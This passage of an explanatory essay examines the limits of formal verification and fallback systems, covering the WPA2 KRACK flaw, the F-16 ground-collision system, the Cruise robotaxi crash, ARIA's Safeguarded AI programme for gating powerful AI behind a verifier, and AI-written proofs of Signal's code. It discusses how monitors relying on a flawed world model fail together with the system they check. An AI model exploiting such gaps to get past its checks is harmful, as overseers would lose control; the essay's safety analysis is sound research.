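Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their findings didn't contradict the proof. The key did stay secret, and the identities were correct. People wanted the handshake to prevent anyone else from reading their messages, but for that the specification required only that the key stay secret. The model caused this gap in the specification. It didn't include key installation, so it couldn't express the missing rule, "install each key only once". Similarly, the warehouse cart's engineers couldn't forbid blocking exits because their model had no exits.

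Vanhoef has said that he found the flaw while checking a different paper. He was looking at code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. A proof about the existing model could never have prompted that question. Twelve years of testing and daily use on an enormous number of devices hadn't prompted it either, so the episode doesn't favour testing over proof. Most trials would have missed the flaw because the devices worked normally.

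Manufacturers could repair the flaw without replacing the protocol. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) modelled key installation and packet numbering, and proved that the repaired protocol resists attacks of this type. Formal methods could handle the missing step quite easily once somebody had noticed it. The 2020 proof improves on the 2005 one by covering a gap that was already known, and one can infer little from it about steps that both models leave out.

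### Fallback in a fighter jet

Neither of the best-documented fallback systems in service has a full formal guarantee. They are still useful evidence, because proposals for runtime checking depend on a fallback that works in the physical world.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to come too close to the terrain, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and hands control back to the pilot. Its logic is similar to that of Simplex, which also switches while recovery is still possible. Engineers established the system's safety mainly through simulation and flight tests.

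By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the diving aircraft up. It would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. In other cases, investigators have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered unaided, so the total is an expert estimate, though probably a good one.

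The system works so well partly because its designers gave it three priorities in strict order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent a crash. If it took over whenever the aircraft flew near the ground, it would be useless in a low-flying fighter and pilots would switch it off, so the designers made it wait until a competent pilot would almost certainly have acted already.

Waiting that long makes the accuracy of the terrain map critical. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second, so if a ridge is 60 metres higher than the map shows, the system has about half a second less than it calculates. Designers can add a buffer for known errors in the map and in the aircraft's position, but not for a tower that the map omits. The check would keep passing until the aircraft hit the tower. The map is the world model here, and the fallback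 uses it too.

Pulling up is an unusually good fallback because the ground doesn't move and the danger is always below. If an aircraft still has enough speed, climbing away from a mountain hardly ever makes things worse.

### Fallback in a robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software was programmed to pull over after certain collisions to avoid blocking traffic, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet before making its final stop.

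Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel published an investigation in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the prescribed response was to pull over. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, so its representation of the scene contained no reason for the car to stay still.

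The collision shows what a proof about the taxi's fallback would have needed to cover, though it doesn't contradict any theorem, because nobody had formally verified the taxi. Suppose engineers had proved that after every collision the car reaches the kerb without hitting another detected object. The car could have satisfied that specification while dragging someone it no longer detected. A better specification would forbid moving while a person might be under the car. To meet it, the car would need a way to tell whether someone might be there, which it evidently lacked.

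The same error also disabled any check that relied on the taxi's own representation of the scene. A monitor using that representation would have shown a clear path to the kerb. Wang and colleagues warned that planning and evaluation can fail together in learned world models, and here the same problem affected a fallback.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. Staying put is clearly right for this crash, but it would be wrong if the car had stopped on a railway crossing or beside a fire, which is why the designers had wanted it to pull over. An F-16 has one good response to its emergency, but a taxi has to diagnose the emergency before choosing a response, just after something has gone wrong with its perception or predictions.

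### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

None of these systems tests the full proposal, in which a verifier checks a powerful AI's plans against a conservative model of the physical world. In the comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration project "and perhaps lose my bet". Hatfield-Dodds doesn't give the terms of the bet, and nobody in the exchange reports an outcome. Another commenter thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the position paper, and named the projects funded by ARIA as the coming tests.

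The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the position paper's lead author. Under the original plan, mathematicians would create languages for world models, specifications and proofs, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would apply the results to real problems such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials. Ammann, who became the programme's director in 2026, writes in the updated thesis that the programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying gatekeeper.

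The mathematical part went ahead, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian theory came up earlier. Work on applications also began, and in April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine British teams, two led from Oxford, would work on quantitative safety guarantees.

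The machine-learning part ended in November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon do most of what the specialised ones were meant for, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for building models and checking proofs.

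ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for the physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress. The programme had hoped to show that releasing dangerous AI through a gatekeeper was safer than releasing it through a general-purpose chat service, but companies were already releasing such AI openly. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

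ARIA gave believable reasons for the change of plan that had nothing to do with conservative world models failing, so the change isn't evidence that they fail. The second round on electricity grids or supply chains, which will no longer take place, would have been one of the few direct tests of whether such models can be both sound and useful outside software. It is still unknown whether critics were right to expect the physical part to be too hard.

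In one of the surviving physical projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and picked out promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. The team has made progress on modelling but is still some way short of a guarantee for a working supply chain.

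The cybersecurity work is newer. In an essay, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20 million to fast-moving teams and asked whether AI-assisted proof was ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs. By early December 2026, ARIA had given £22 million to eight projects, with subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme page reports no verified system in service from any part of the programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

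The design of the new projects makes them a promising test. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants describes a further call, opened in September, that requires builders to state their assumptions and the attackers they have in mind, prove the key security properties, and work in eight-week cycles. A separate team then attacks each verified system. If that team publishes how it gets in, whether through the proved code, the specification or an unstated assumption, the results would extend the audits of verified software to new systems under a common procedure.

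ARIA has also moved towards the critics on one point. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds work to help people audit those specs and assumptions. This is close to Hatfield-Dodds's point about moving the difficulty around, though Ammann sees it as a reason to build better tools.

### Proofs about software already in use

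Other organisations produced larger demonstrations in 2026. In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the code of Signal, whose encryption also protects WhatsApp. A Punjabi-language news report by ETV Bharat (2026) describes the method. Researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean to prove that the code meets them. The work took four weeks.

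The proof covers the code that runs on people's devices as well as the protocol's design. A proof about running code has to deal with whatever steps the code takes, so it is harder to omit one entirely, as happened with Wi-Fi. The specification can still be too weak. Nobody will read six million lines to check what the agents did, so confidence depends on the specifications and on Lean, in which Trail of Bits had found a serious fault two months earlier.

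In one useful check, DeepMind's researchers put two real bugs, which Signal's developers had already fixed, back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved the altered version insecure, which shows that the specifications weren't vacuous. It doesn't show much more, since a method that caught only a quarter of such bugs would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching both, and the researchers knew in advance what kind of bug they were looking for.

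The cost of formal verification is falling fast. According to Inc. Russia, a tool built by university researcher Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months. seL4's original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Sun has since joined &Truth, a start-up that has raised $70 million to automate verification.

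Inc. Russia also quotes sceptics inside the industry. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further faults in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson sells testing, and Inc. Russia doesn't say whether the faults were in the proved parts or around them. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, two of the people behind seL4, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI also writes the specifications. Their warning carries more weight because they run a company that sells verification.

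Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that the designers of ordinary applications can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Signal's goals are unusually easy to write down because cryptographers have spent decades defining what a secure message is. Warehouses and most software have no comparable definition.

### Which records reach the public

A handful of cases can't give a failure rate, partly because failures are much more likely to be published than uneventful operation. Nobody has a reason to write a paper about a verified kernel that runs for a year without incident, but the Wi-Fi flaw got a name, a website and headlines around the world.

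Suppose 100 verified systems are in service, and 10 of them fail through a gap in a specification or model. If researchers describe every failure but only one in ten of the systems that run without trouble, readers will hear about 10 failures and 9 successes. They may conclude that verified systems fail more than half the time, rather than 10 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but reporting on well-known security flaws probably does overstate the failure rate.

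Other pressures have the opposite effect. Organisations choose which demonstrations to announce, and most accounts of a success come from people with a stake in it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, now heads ARIA, which cites HACMS to justify its own programme. The attackers did fail in the HACMS trial, as reported, but outsiders have not repeated it.

Companies may also leave the worst part of a failure out of their reports. Cruise's first written report to the federal road-safety regulator didn't mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. If regulators had relied on that report, they would have recorded an ordinary collision caused by a human driver, with no sign that the taxi's fallback had failed.

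An absence of reported failures is also hard to interpret when few people use a system or nobody is looking for the fault. The Wi-Fi handshake had no reported failures for twelve years after its proof, though it was vulnerable the whole time. Verified software has often had little exposure. Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reports that DARPA was still urging the armed forces to adopt its resilient software tools years after the helicopter trials.

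Most of these cases lack a measure of exposure. The Air Force knows how many hours its F-16s fly, so it can compare the rate of crashes into the ground before and after 2014, allowing for changes in training and missions. A similar comparison for verified software would require knowing how many systems were in use, how long they had run and how hard anyone had tried to break them. No public register seems to collect this information.
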